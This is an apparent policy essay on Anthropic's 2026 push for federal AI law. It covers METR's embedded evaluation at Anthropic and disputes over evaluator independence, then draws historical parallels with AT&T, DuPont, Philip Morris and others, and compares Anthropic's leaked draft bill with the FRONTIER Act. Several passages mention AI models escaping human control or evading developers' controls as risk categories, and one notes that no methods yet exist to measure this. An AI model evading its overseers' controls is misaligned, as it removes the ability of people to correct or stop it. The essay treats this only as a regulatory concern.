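Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that any test of a finished model, like the 30-day government review, comes too late to catch problems that arise during training. Apollo's business is testing models, and it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to gain from the idea.

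Six days after the essay, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a team from METR had started work.

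Anthropic provides the six-member METR team with equipment and space in its offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasizes that Anthropic can't veto the publication of the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

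METR had already spent most of an 11-week study examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The results, published on November 5, show what such terms mean in practice. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data, but it did not have unrestricted access.

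METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose this because it had kept the right to disclose redactions. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but readers must now trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

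Some evidence suggests that METR deserves that trust. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that judgment.

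### The dispute over independence

Karpf doubts that such independence can last. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He thinks a better comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

Karpf's argument is mostly about pay. He says Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn similar salaries, he argues, the money will have to come from people invested in the company. If they earn much less, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

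METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, which answers the first half of that argument but not the second. People also move between these organizations. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee had recently left for METR. Curi also reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some White House officials and AI executives regard the existing evaluators as too close to the companies.

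Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture has fewer ties to the small world of AI safety, but it helps customers deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to want models released. A government inspector would avoid both problems and could also act on what they found. Gyges's point about authority is the strongest criticism because choosing a better evaluator would not address it.

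Independence wouldn't be enough either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Officials who hear that auditors are working inside Anthropic may imagine something like a financial audit. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

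### A proof or a substitute

A voluntary step announced alongside a call for law can prove that a rule is workable. After METR's work at Anthropic, a company will find it harder to claim that outsiders can't examine its training without exposing its secrets. Legislators also learned from the work what a rule should cover, such as who decides on redactions. In November, Amodei described Anthropic's voluntary actions as "a demonstration of our belief" in the law he was proposing, and said he hoped to formalize them over time.

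But the demonstration can also make the law look less urgent, and the events of that autumn fit this worry rather well. Altman promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. The White House accord of September 29 included outside auditors or evaluators but imposed no legal duty. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's team, for example, will be at OpenAI for four months and cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

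OpenAI said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. So a rival did follow Anthropic's example, as the Race to the Top predicts, but it could then stop at a weaker voluntary standard and still look respectable. A law might have prevented this by specifying what access evaluators must get.

Officials had no bill text to consider when Anthropic made its pledge in September. Mowshowitz reported that Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said in October that ideas like those in the pacing essay were so new that Anthropic was still working out "if or how" to turn them into policy language. A month later, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of his principles for legislation. The delay was short by the standards of Congress, but long enough for the voluntary version to reach the White House first. If Anthropic had published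 even a rough draft clause with the pledge, it would have been harder to treat the promise as the whole policy.

### Which versions of the worry remain

Anthropic's statements refute the accusation that it tells governments to "just trust us", at least in public. They also keep officials who follow the subject closely from being misled about what the RSP can do. The donation and the evaluators make it hard to argue that the company says this only for show.

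Statements that voluntary commitments are not enough have much less effect on officials who look at the industry as a whole. Anthropic can say this about its own promises, but it can't add that caveat to OpenAI's promises or to an accord that six companies signed. Officials who want to avoid legislating can also quote the promises and leave out the rest, as Speaker Johnson did with the accord.

If the worry is that Anthropic's existence reassures people, saying that voluntary commitments are not enough will hardly help. The company says AI could be catastrophic while continuing to build it, and many people will judge its beliefs more by what it does than by what it says. If the worry is that Anthropic's requests set the upper limit for legislation, the statement leaves open what would be enough. Anthropic's answer in 2025 was a transparency law, which Anthropic itself said a year later was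 too little.

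## Leading firms that backed regulation of their own industries

AT&T, the large Chicago meatpackers, DuPont, Philip Morris and Microsoft all asked for binding rules on their own industries before Anthropic did, and each time a law or treaty followed. These cases bear mainly on premise 4, that a company's advocacy doesn't make up for whatever complacency it causes. They can't show how often a leader's support succeeds, because people forget the campaigns that produced no law. They are more useful for showing what kind of law such support produces. The questions for each case are whether the law required more than the company already did, who lost from it, and whether the company gave its support before or after a law looked likely.

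### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the best-known explanation of such campaigns in a 1983 article in the magazine *Regulation*. His example was laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists publicly argued for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for a day. Politicians could please both groups while citing only the Baptists' reasons, and the two groups never had to meet.

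The best place to look for a bootlegger's influence is the details of a law. Baptists would also have welcomed a crackdown on illegal sales, but bootleggers wanted only the shops closed. If a law closes the shops and ignores the illegal trade, bootleggers may have helped shape it.

A law that enriches bootleggers can still reduce drinking, so a law isn't necessarily bad because a company profits from it. A company can also support a law for both profit and moral reasons, and Anthropic may be doing so.

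### AT&T and the state commissions

After AT&T's telephone patents expired in 1894, thousands of independent companies entered the market. Average revenue per telephone fell from $90 in 1894 to $43 in 1907, according to Gabel's history of telephone regulation, *Federalism*. AT&T began asking for state regulatory commissions in 1906. Theodore Vail, who returned as president in 1907, became the policy's most famous advocate but did not start it.

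AT&T supported state regulation mainly to protect its profits in the biggest cities. New York and Chicago produced about 35% of its local companies' earnings, at returns of 13% to 16% when capital cost about 5%. A city government might cut telephone rates or let a competitor in, whereas a state commission would look at earnings across the whole state, where losses in competitive towns would hide the big-city profits. In Wisconsin, where AT&T was the leading supporter of state regulation, it offered to open its books and expected the legislature to keep competitors out of Milwaukee in return.

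Vail was frank about this trade. According to a newspaper report, *For Public Control*, he told shareholders that public regulation had come to stay and ought to. His 1910 annual report, as quoted by the libertarian Mises Wire, said that competition and regulation "are inconsistent with each other, and cannot be had at the same time". He also had a public-spirited argument. *Universal Service* (Mueller, 1997) explains that Vail's slogan "universal service" originally meant a single network on which everyone could call everyone else. Competing networks didn't connect, so many businesses had to rent telephones from both.

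The number of states with an agency that regulated telephones rose from one in 1902 to 39 by 1913, according to AT&T surveys used in Wallsten (2007), *Telecommunications Regulation in U.S. States*. His analysis suggests that telephones spread more slowly in states with regulators, although requiring regulators to approve mergers may have helped. If regulation did slow the spread of telephones, it hurt would-be customers as well as the independent companies.

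Scholars differ on whether AT&T created the demand for these commissions. Gabel found little public interest outside the largest cities, and no member of the public appeared at New York's upstate hearings. Wallsten gives more weight to popular anger at corruption and big corporations, which was leading to calls for public ownership. He argues that utilities chose the mildest form of control available. Either way, AT&T expected the commissions to have little effect on its prices.

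### The meatpackers and the 1906 inspection law

The large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection long before 1906, once they saw that it could help them sell meat. European countries had banned American pork over fears of disease, and an 1891 law provided taxpayer-funded inspection of exports. J. Ogden Armour, who ran one of the biggest companies, later wrote that inspection "puts the stamp of legitimacy" on its products. So binding rules can reassure the public just as voluntary ones can.

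In February 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in the packinghouses, and meat sales fell. Three months later the Senate passed a bill by Albert Beveridge that made inspection compulsory for meat sold across state lines, allowed the government to set sanitary standards, and charged the companies for the inspectors. The packers fought the bill, and *Playing the Defense* (Newman, 2024) describes how they worked with allies in the House on a version that kept compulsory inspection but made taxpayers pay for it. Their representative told Congress that they would accept any number of inspectors as long as the packers didn't have to pay for them, and that small companies should be inspected too. Armour's company then promised to strongly support the law.

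The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big packers had wanted the law because it would burden small competitors. Newman, a fellow of the Mises Institute, agrees that it burdened them, but he says reformers and politicians started the campaign and the packers rewrote a bill they had feared. The number of interstate meatpackers fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, while Armour's profits rose from 6% to over 9% of its net worth. New sanitary rules cost small packers more because their buildings were older, and the government refused inspectors to some companies it considered too small to be worth the expense.

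Newman is less convincing when he treats the health benefits as minor. *The "Tuberculous Cattle Trust"* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2004) argues that diseased meat and milk were a serious danger. Federal inspectors condemned 288,000 cattle and more than 500,000 hogs for tuberculosis between 1906 and 1916. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that bovine tuberculosis killed about 15,000 Americans a year around 1917, though mostly through milk, which meat inspection did not cover. *The Origins of Economic Regulation in the United States* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2019) finds little evidence that the industry captured the inspecting bureau before the Second World War.

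The 1891 law also fits Kolko's theory poorly. Libecap (1992), in *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection*, traces it partly to local slaughterhouses and farmers who resented the big packers' power, so the big packers' opponents wanted regulation too. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* likewise attributes the 1906 federal food and drug law to a mix of reformers, producers seeking an advantage, and journalists and officials with interests of their own.

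### DuPont and the ozone layer

In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American capacity for making CFCs, chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and insulating foam. Two chemists suggested in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont responded by promising to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, a condition rather like the one in Anthropic's original promise to pause. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, report that DuPont also asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence. According to Greenpeace's hostile account, *Du Pont*, a trade magazine in 1975 quoted the company's chairman calling the theory "a science fiction tale".

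The United States restricted CFCs in aerosols. European companies kept selling them, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. DuPont then helped organize an industry alliance against further rules. DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when scientific estimates of ozone damage fell and the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulating.

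DuPont came out in favor of international limits on CFCs in September 1986. By then, British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded that growing production would cause significant ozone loss. A lawsuit by the Natural Resources Defense Council had also forced the Environmental Protection Agency to agree to decide on domestic CFC production by that year, according to the group's article *Clean Air Warrior*. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

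DuPont also stood to make money. CFCs had become barely profitable. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the skill to make them. Customers would not pay that much unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont's leaders said they had simply followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe describe a coalition of "the green and the greedy", and think the treaty needed scientific evidence, political pressure and commercial incentives together.

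This case stands out because the rules went far beyond what DuPont wanted. The company wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted ten. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve CFC production by 2000. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In 1990, governments agreed to phase them out by 2000. Congress then taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes DuPont had planned to sell.

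In January 1990, DuPont testified that moving the deadline to mid-1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project. By 1991, DuPont executives were urging the EPA to speed up, and the United States later set a deadline of the end of 1995. In 1986, the industry had greatly weakened its case for delay by conceding that it could develop substitutes within five years. Small producers, especially in developing countries, lost the most because they couldn't compete in the new market.

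### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, spent years fighting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which claimed authority over tobacco in 1996. The company was reconsidering its opposition before the Supreme Court rejected that claim in 2000. Landman, writing for the campaign group PR Watch, describes a 1998 memo in which a company lawyer recommended supporting FDA regulation to preserve the principle that adults may choose to smoke. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* describes a 1999 presentation that suggested it would be "desirable to work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions.

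McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco*, examined internal documents that Philip Morris had released under a legal settlement. They concluded that the company asked for a law regulating tobacco because it hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and responsible and help it in court. Its bad image was hurting its share price, its political influence and its employees' morale. The company's own market research found that 63% of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005).

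Congress passed the law in 2009 after several failed attempts. It let the FDA review new products, demand information about ingredients and require larger warnings. It also banned most flavored cigarettes but exempted menthol, and it did not allow the agency to ban cigarettes outright. Several of Philip Morris's rivals opposed the bill and nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's best-selling brand. Their objection was that limits on advertising and new products make it harder to take customers from the leader.

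Major health groups supported the bill, but others thought the company had fooled these groups. PR Watch's *The Untold Story of How & Why Philip Morris is Pushing for FDA Regulation* argues that the bill contained many, and probably most, of the measures the company preferred, and that it divided the anti-smoking movement, as a 1996 company plan had intended. However, PR Watch was campaigning against the company, and a measure that Philip Morris liked could still have reduced smoking. The law clearly demanded more than the company had been doing voluntarily.

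Enforcing the law has been harder. The FDA proposed picture warnings in 2011, cigarette companies sued, and a court struck the warnings down the next year. *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages* reports that the agency issued a new set in 2020 and that the companies were still winning postponements in December 2022, thirteen years after the law passed.

### Microsoft and facial recognition

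The case closest to AI policy is Microsoft's campaign for a facial recognition law. In July 2018, its president, Brad Smith, called for government regulation of the technology, which the company sold. That December he warned of a commercial race to the bottom and announced principles that Microsoft would follow without waiting for a law. In 2019, Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, considered a privacy bill with similar provisions, but the bill failed.

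The state passed a narrower law in March 2020. Government agencies had to publish a report before using facial recognition, have trained people review important decisions, and in most cases get a warrant for ongoing surveillance. Companies selling the technology to them had to let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias. The sponsor, Senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. Smith praised the law, which closely matched the company's principles and placed most of its requirements on the agencies. The law didn't regulate private companies' own use of facial recognition.

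The American Civil Liberties Union had wanted a moratorium on government use. The group could fairly argue that Microsoft had helped replace a ban with a set of procedures, but it isn't clear that a moratorium would have passed without Microsoft. The law also allowed stricter local rules, and King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using the technology in 2021. Microsoft also went further than the law in June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence, when it said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until Congress regulated the technology.

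| Company | What followed | More than it already did? | Who lost | When it gave its support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | State commissions, 39 by 1913 | Little | Independent telephone companies and probably some customers | From 1906, as rivals and cities threatened its profits |
| Large meatpackers | Inspection law, 1906 | Somewhat, but small companies had to change more | Small packers | After the Senate had passed a harsher bill |
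| DuPont | Treaty of 1987, later tightened | Yes, and eventually far more | Small CFC producers | 1986, when strict American rules looked likely |
| Philip Morris | Tobacco law, 2009 | Yes, though courts delayed parts of it | Rival cigarette companies | After the FDA had first tried to regulate |
| Microsoft | Washington State law, 2020 | Little | Supporters of a moratorium | 2018, before a state law looked likely |

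### When voluntary programs took the place of law

In two other cases, industries offered voluntary action instead of asking for a law. One was Responsible Care, a program the American chemical industry started after the Bhopal disaster. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 article by Andrew King and Michael Lenox, tested the program by comparing members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members did not improve faster than nonmembers, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

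The program had no outside audits at the time and no explicit penalties for breaking its rules. King and Lenox concluded that companies could enjoy its reputation without doing the work it required. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reached a similar result in 2013, estimating that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants outside the program. Neither study was an experiment, so unmeasured differences between the companies may explain part of the gap. But if the program had greatly reduced pollution, the researchers should have seen some sign of it.

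Responsible Care did not keep the industry free of regulation. Congress passed a law in 1986 requiring companies to report toxic emissions, and these compulsory reports let King and Lenox check the program's results. The program may have helped delay a later law on security. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a Senate committee unanimously approved a bill to protect chemical plants from terrorists. The industry opposed the bill and adopted a security code under Responsible Care. The bill failed, and Congress didn't authorize federal security standards until 2006.

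Germany offers a clearer example, because the government and industry made an open bargain. In the early 1990s, the government was considering an energy tax and a rule requiring companies to use their waste heat. Industry associations pledged in 1995 to reduce carbon dioxide emissions relative to output or energy use by up to 20% by 2005, and strengthened the pledge in 1996. In return, the government shelved the heat rule and agreed to give voluntary action priority over a tax. The strengthened pledge used 1990 as its baseline, so industry could also count improvements from closing old East German factories.

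The bargain lasted until voters replaced the government with a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, which introduced an energy tax in 1999. Manufacturers paid a fifth of the normal rate on much of their energy. So the pledge at most delayed the tax by a few years, and industry remained strong enough to get the lower rate.

### What made some laws stricter

DuPont's case produced the strictest rules, but the main pressure for them came from outside the company. The ozone hole frightened the public, a lawsuit had set a deadline for the EPA, and environmental groups kept asking for stricter rules after DuPont began supporting regulation. DuPont's support meant that governments no longer had to worry that the leading producer would call a phase-out impossible. The meatpackers also accepted compulsory inspection only after reformers had got a tougher bill through the Senate. AT&T, by contrast,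 could largely choose which level of government would regulate it.

This makes timing a poor test of whether a company's support is useful. People admire a company that asks for a law before anyone forces it to, but that company can ask for a law that suits it. A company that gives in late may be less sincere and still accept much stricter rules. This suggests Anthropic's support would achieve more if others were already pressing for tougher rules than it wanted.

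It also helped that DuPont could make money under the new rules by replacing a cheap product with an expensive one. Its customers could bear the cost because CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator. The treaty also let governments tighten the limits when the scientific findings got worse, so the weak deal of 1987 did not become permanent. Washington's facial recognition law had no comparable way to become stricter, and campaigners who wanted more had to start again with local governments.

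### Why AI may be different

Anthropic has no equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A refrigerator works just as well with a less harmful chemical, but the abilities that make an AI model dangerous are often the ones customers pay for. For example, a model good at finding software flaws can help a defender or an attacker. Anthropic could profit from rules that reward better safeguards, but a strict limit on model capabilities would restrict what it can sell. It therefore has less reason than DuPont had to welcome each tightening of the rules.

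Progress is also harder to measure with AI than it was with CFCs. Scientists could count the tons of CFCs that companies produced and detect chlorine compounds in the atmosphere. Without comparable measurements of AI risk, a company can dispute the need for a stricter rule for much longer.

Anthropic is also less dominant than most of these companies were. DuPont's decision changed what the whole chemical industry could credibly say, whereas OpenAI and Google have opposed a bill in Massachusetts that Anthropic supports. International agreement may be harder too. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated DuPont's business, and DuPont backed the ozone treaty only after American officials assured it that European producers would not gain an advantage. An AI treaty would need to cover Chinese labs, some of which publish their models for anyone to download.

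The biggest difference is that neither DuPont nor Philip Morris had Anthropic's reputation for caution. DuPont played down the danger for a decade, and Philip Morris wanted regulation partly because the public disliked the company. Their cases are therefore little help in judging whether a trusted company can make people complacent.

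## Anthropic's 2026 proposals for federal law

In 2026 Anthropic made three proposals to Congress: a policy framework in June, a confidential draft bill that leaked in October, and five principles that Amodei published in November. The draft bill was the main problem, because on several important points it asked for less than a bipartisan bill introduced in July. A company that asks for a law can still weaken it by asking for too little, so the draft bears directly on premise 4, that Anthropic's advocacy doesn't make up for any complacency the company causes.

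### The June framework

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework for governments in June. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would then publish a review of it, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models were.

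The framework lists options for stopping a dangerous model. A government agency could act if a company had skipped a required evaluation, hired an unqualified evaluator, or given the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy further models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict models already in use. The framework also lists ways to limit this power, such as requiring the agency to sue for these remedies. In an emergency, a restriction could take effect before a court ruled on it, but it would lapse if the court didn't uphold it.

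Anthropic also recognized that labs might shop around for lenient evaluators. It suggested that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, and recommended published standards and "exploring a licensing system". It opposed federal preemption unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the framework.

Because so much of this is optional, a legislator could write a strict law or a mild one and truthfully say Anthropic had proposed it. But Amodei and Anthropic also set a standard for themselves that month by saying the government should have authority to block dangerous models "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress".

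### The bills already in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. It would have let CAISI license auditors, revoke their licenses and set minimum requirements for their audits. In exchange, it would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk at the legal research group LawAI, judged it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good without narrower preemption.

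On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four cosponsors introduced the core of that draft as the FRONTIER Act. They limited its preemption to state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would still displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois. They also added an emergency power that lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model, even one that a company uses only internally, after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million a day. The company gets a quick hearing, where the government has to prove its case.

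The FRONTIER Act has its own weaknesses. It gives the office that would run the system no money and no power to demand documents. It leaves out the whistleblower protections in the earlier draft. If a court struck down the bill's federal requirements, its override of state laws might survive on its own.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were negotiating a separate bill. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that sources considered it the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Bernie Sanders was preparing a much stricter bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, and Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new agency and certification of new models. By the end of September, the negotiations between Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune had stalled.

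Congress had passed none of these measures by early December. The Great American AI Act survives mainly in the parts that went into the FRONTIER Act. That bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first.

### The leaked draft

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on October 16. The company had been sharing it confidentially with a small number of congressional offices. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, describe a procedure that would work roughly as follows:

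1. Evaluators register with the Commerce Department. They certify themselves, without needing a license, and the department cannot set standards for them.
2. A lab hires an evaluator to examine its practices and models. The lab can pay for this as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.
3. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill has 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department.
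4. The department considers whether the danger meets the bill's threshold. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and it must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.
5. To block the model, the department petitions a federal court. It has to make a detailed case of its own, separate from the evaluator's findings.
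6. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It must consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public.

No other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

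| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| Necessary finding | Imminent catastrophic risk, which the Secretary sets out in writing | Foreseeable and imminent risk from one of three causes, which the court must accept |
| Scale of harm | About 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | About the same |
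| Burden of proof | On the government, at a hearing on the order | On the government, before there is an order |
| Who licenses evaluators | The Commerce Department, for those that monitor the largest developers | Nobody |
| State laws overridden | Transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | The same, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |

If an evaluator concluded that a model already on sale could help someone release a dangerous virus within weeks, either bill would give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would then allow the Secretary to order the company to withdraw the model, and the Secretary would have to defend the order afterward. Anthropic's draft would allow the model to stay on sale until the department had prepared its case and persuaded a judge. Both bills require the government to prove its case,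 but Anthropic's would leave the public exposed to the risk in the meantime.

The draft also dropped most of the framework's milder reasons for intervening. In June, Anthropic had suggested that an agency might stop a company from deploying new models because it had skipped an evaluation or denied an evaluator access, failures that would be fairly easy to prove. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by proving that a disaster was imminent, which would be especially hard if the company had limited what its evaluator could see.

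### The objections

Shakeel Hashim, who writes for Transformer, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He noted some improvements, including better rules on companies' security and provisions for handling containment failures and automated AI research. But he thought the lack of standards for evaluators and the difficulty of blocking a model far outweighed these improvements.

Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". He had made a similar prediction in July about Illinois's audit law, under which labs also pay their own auditors. In his view, the federal government's great advantage over a state is that it can write and update detailed rules for auditors. Anthropic's draft would have replaced the Illinois law without having the federal government write such rules.

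Hashim also objected that only Congress could have strengthened the system once it was in place, because the draft did not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. That is a strange choice for a company that expects AI to change quickly. Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help, might arrive in 2027.

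Nathan Calvin of Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that it required the court to consider the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. A company's lawyers could use that wording to argue against an order, though a judge hearing evidence of an imminent attack would hardly ignore the possible deaths. Calvin also thought the draft would probably make it harder than it is today to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

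The government already has at least one faster method. According to Bullock, on June 12 the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. The government had no procedure designed for such a case and gave Anthropic no due process. The FRONTIER Act would also make its procedure the only federal way to restrict a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin's complaint is more serious for Anthropic's draft because the draft's procedure is much harder to use.

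Mowshowitz saw the June episode as a reason to create a formal emergency power, under which officials would take the model down first and argue about it later. He suspected that Anthropic was putting its business interests first, and that it worried more about enforcement against itself than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. A company that has just lost a product to an improvised order has good reason to want protection from officials, but the FRONTIER Act also offers some of that protection through its written findings, time limits and hearing.

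### What Anthropic agreed to change

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied within days. He said congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework might look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything Anthropic wants in law. He called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and promised that Anthropic would rewrite it to match the framework better and to make clearer that states keep an important role in areas such as standards for evaluators and rules on a lab's ability to shut down a model.

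Cimino conceded less on blocking models. He said the bar couldn't be so high that the government never used the power when needed, but he wanted courts to apply "a meaningful standard". He compared the procedure to urgent action against chemical or workplace dangers, and said the draft left export controls and other national security powers in place. Mowshowitz answered that chemical and workplace dangers are ordinary, while a mistake with frontier AI could be impossible to undo. He added that even workplace safety law lets the government get a temporary court order without first notifying the employer.

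Cimino defended the harm threshold by saying it came from California law. It did, but California's SB 53 uses the threshold to decide which risks a company must plan for and report, while the draft used it to decide when the government could step in. The FRONTIER Act uses about the same threshold for its emergency power, so the draft was no weaker on this point. Cimino said it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the threshold anyway. Mowshowitz thought incidents like the Hugging Face breach had strengthened the case for lowering it.

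Amodei gave his own explanation in a December reply to a critic, which appears in full in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese news report. He admitted that Anthropic had made mistakes by packaging the text to look like a complete bill and by making its preemption too broad. He said he hadn't read the draft because it wasn't a serious attempt to pass a bill. If it had been, he said, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks discussing it with lawmakers in Washington.

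This is hard to reconcile with the company's response when the draft leaked. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026). The offices that received the draft could not have known that Amodei hadn't read it, and would reasonably have taken it as a guide to what Anthropic would accept.

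Amodei still defends using the courts. He argues that an agency with unlimited power to block models can be careless or lenient because nobody makes it explain its decisions, while one that must justify itself to a judge often becomes more rigorous. This is a good argument against giving officials unlimited discretion, but a weaker one against the FRONTIER Act, which already requires the Secretary to give written reasons and defend them at a hearing.

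### The November principles

Amodei proposed five elements for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier AI. The speed limits would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In his December reply, he described the fifth element as slowing development by blocking models on safety grounds.

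These principles go well beyond the leaked draft. Evaluators would have access similar to an employee's, and the government could slow model development as well as stop a release. Amodei also changed the emphasis on preemption. The June framework would have let a strong federal law replace state laws on the same functions, but in December he said federal law should mainly be a minimum that states could exceed. Under such a law, California and Illinois could keep strengthening their own laws.

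But the principles are not a bill, and the October draft showed how much of Anthropic's ideas can be lost when it writes legislative text. The principles don't settle who would license evaluators or whether officials could act before going to court. Amodei says Anthropic may not write legislative language again. It might instead offer a looser framework for members of Congress to draw on, then support their bills or seek to amend them depending on how well they fit it. The proposals have so far had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

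### Should companies draft their own rules?

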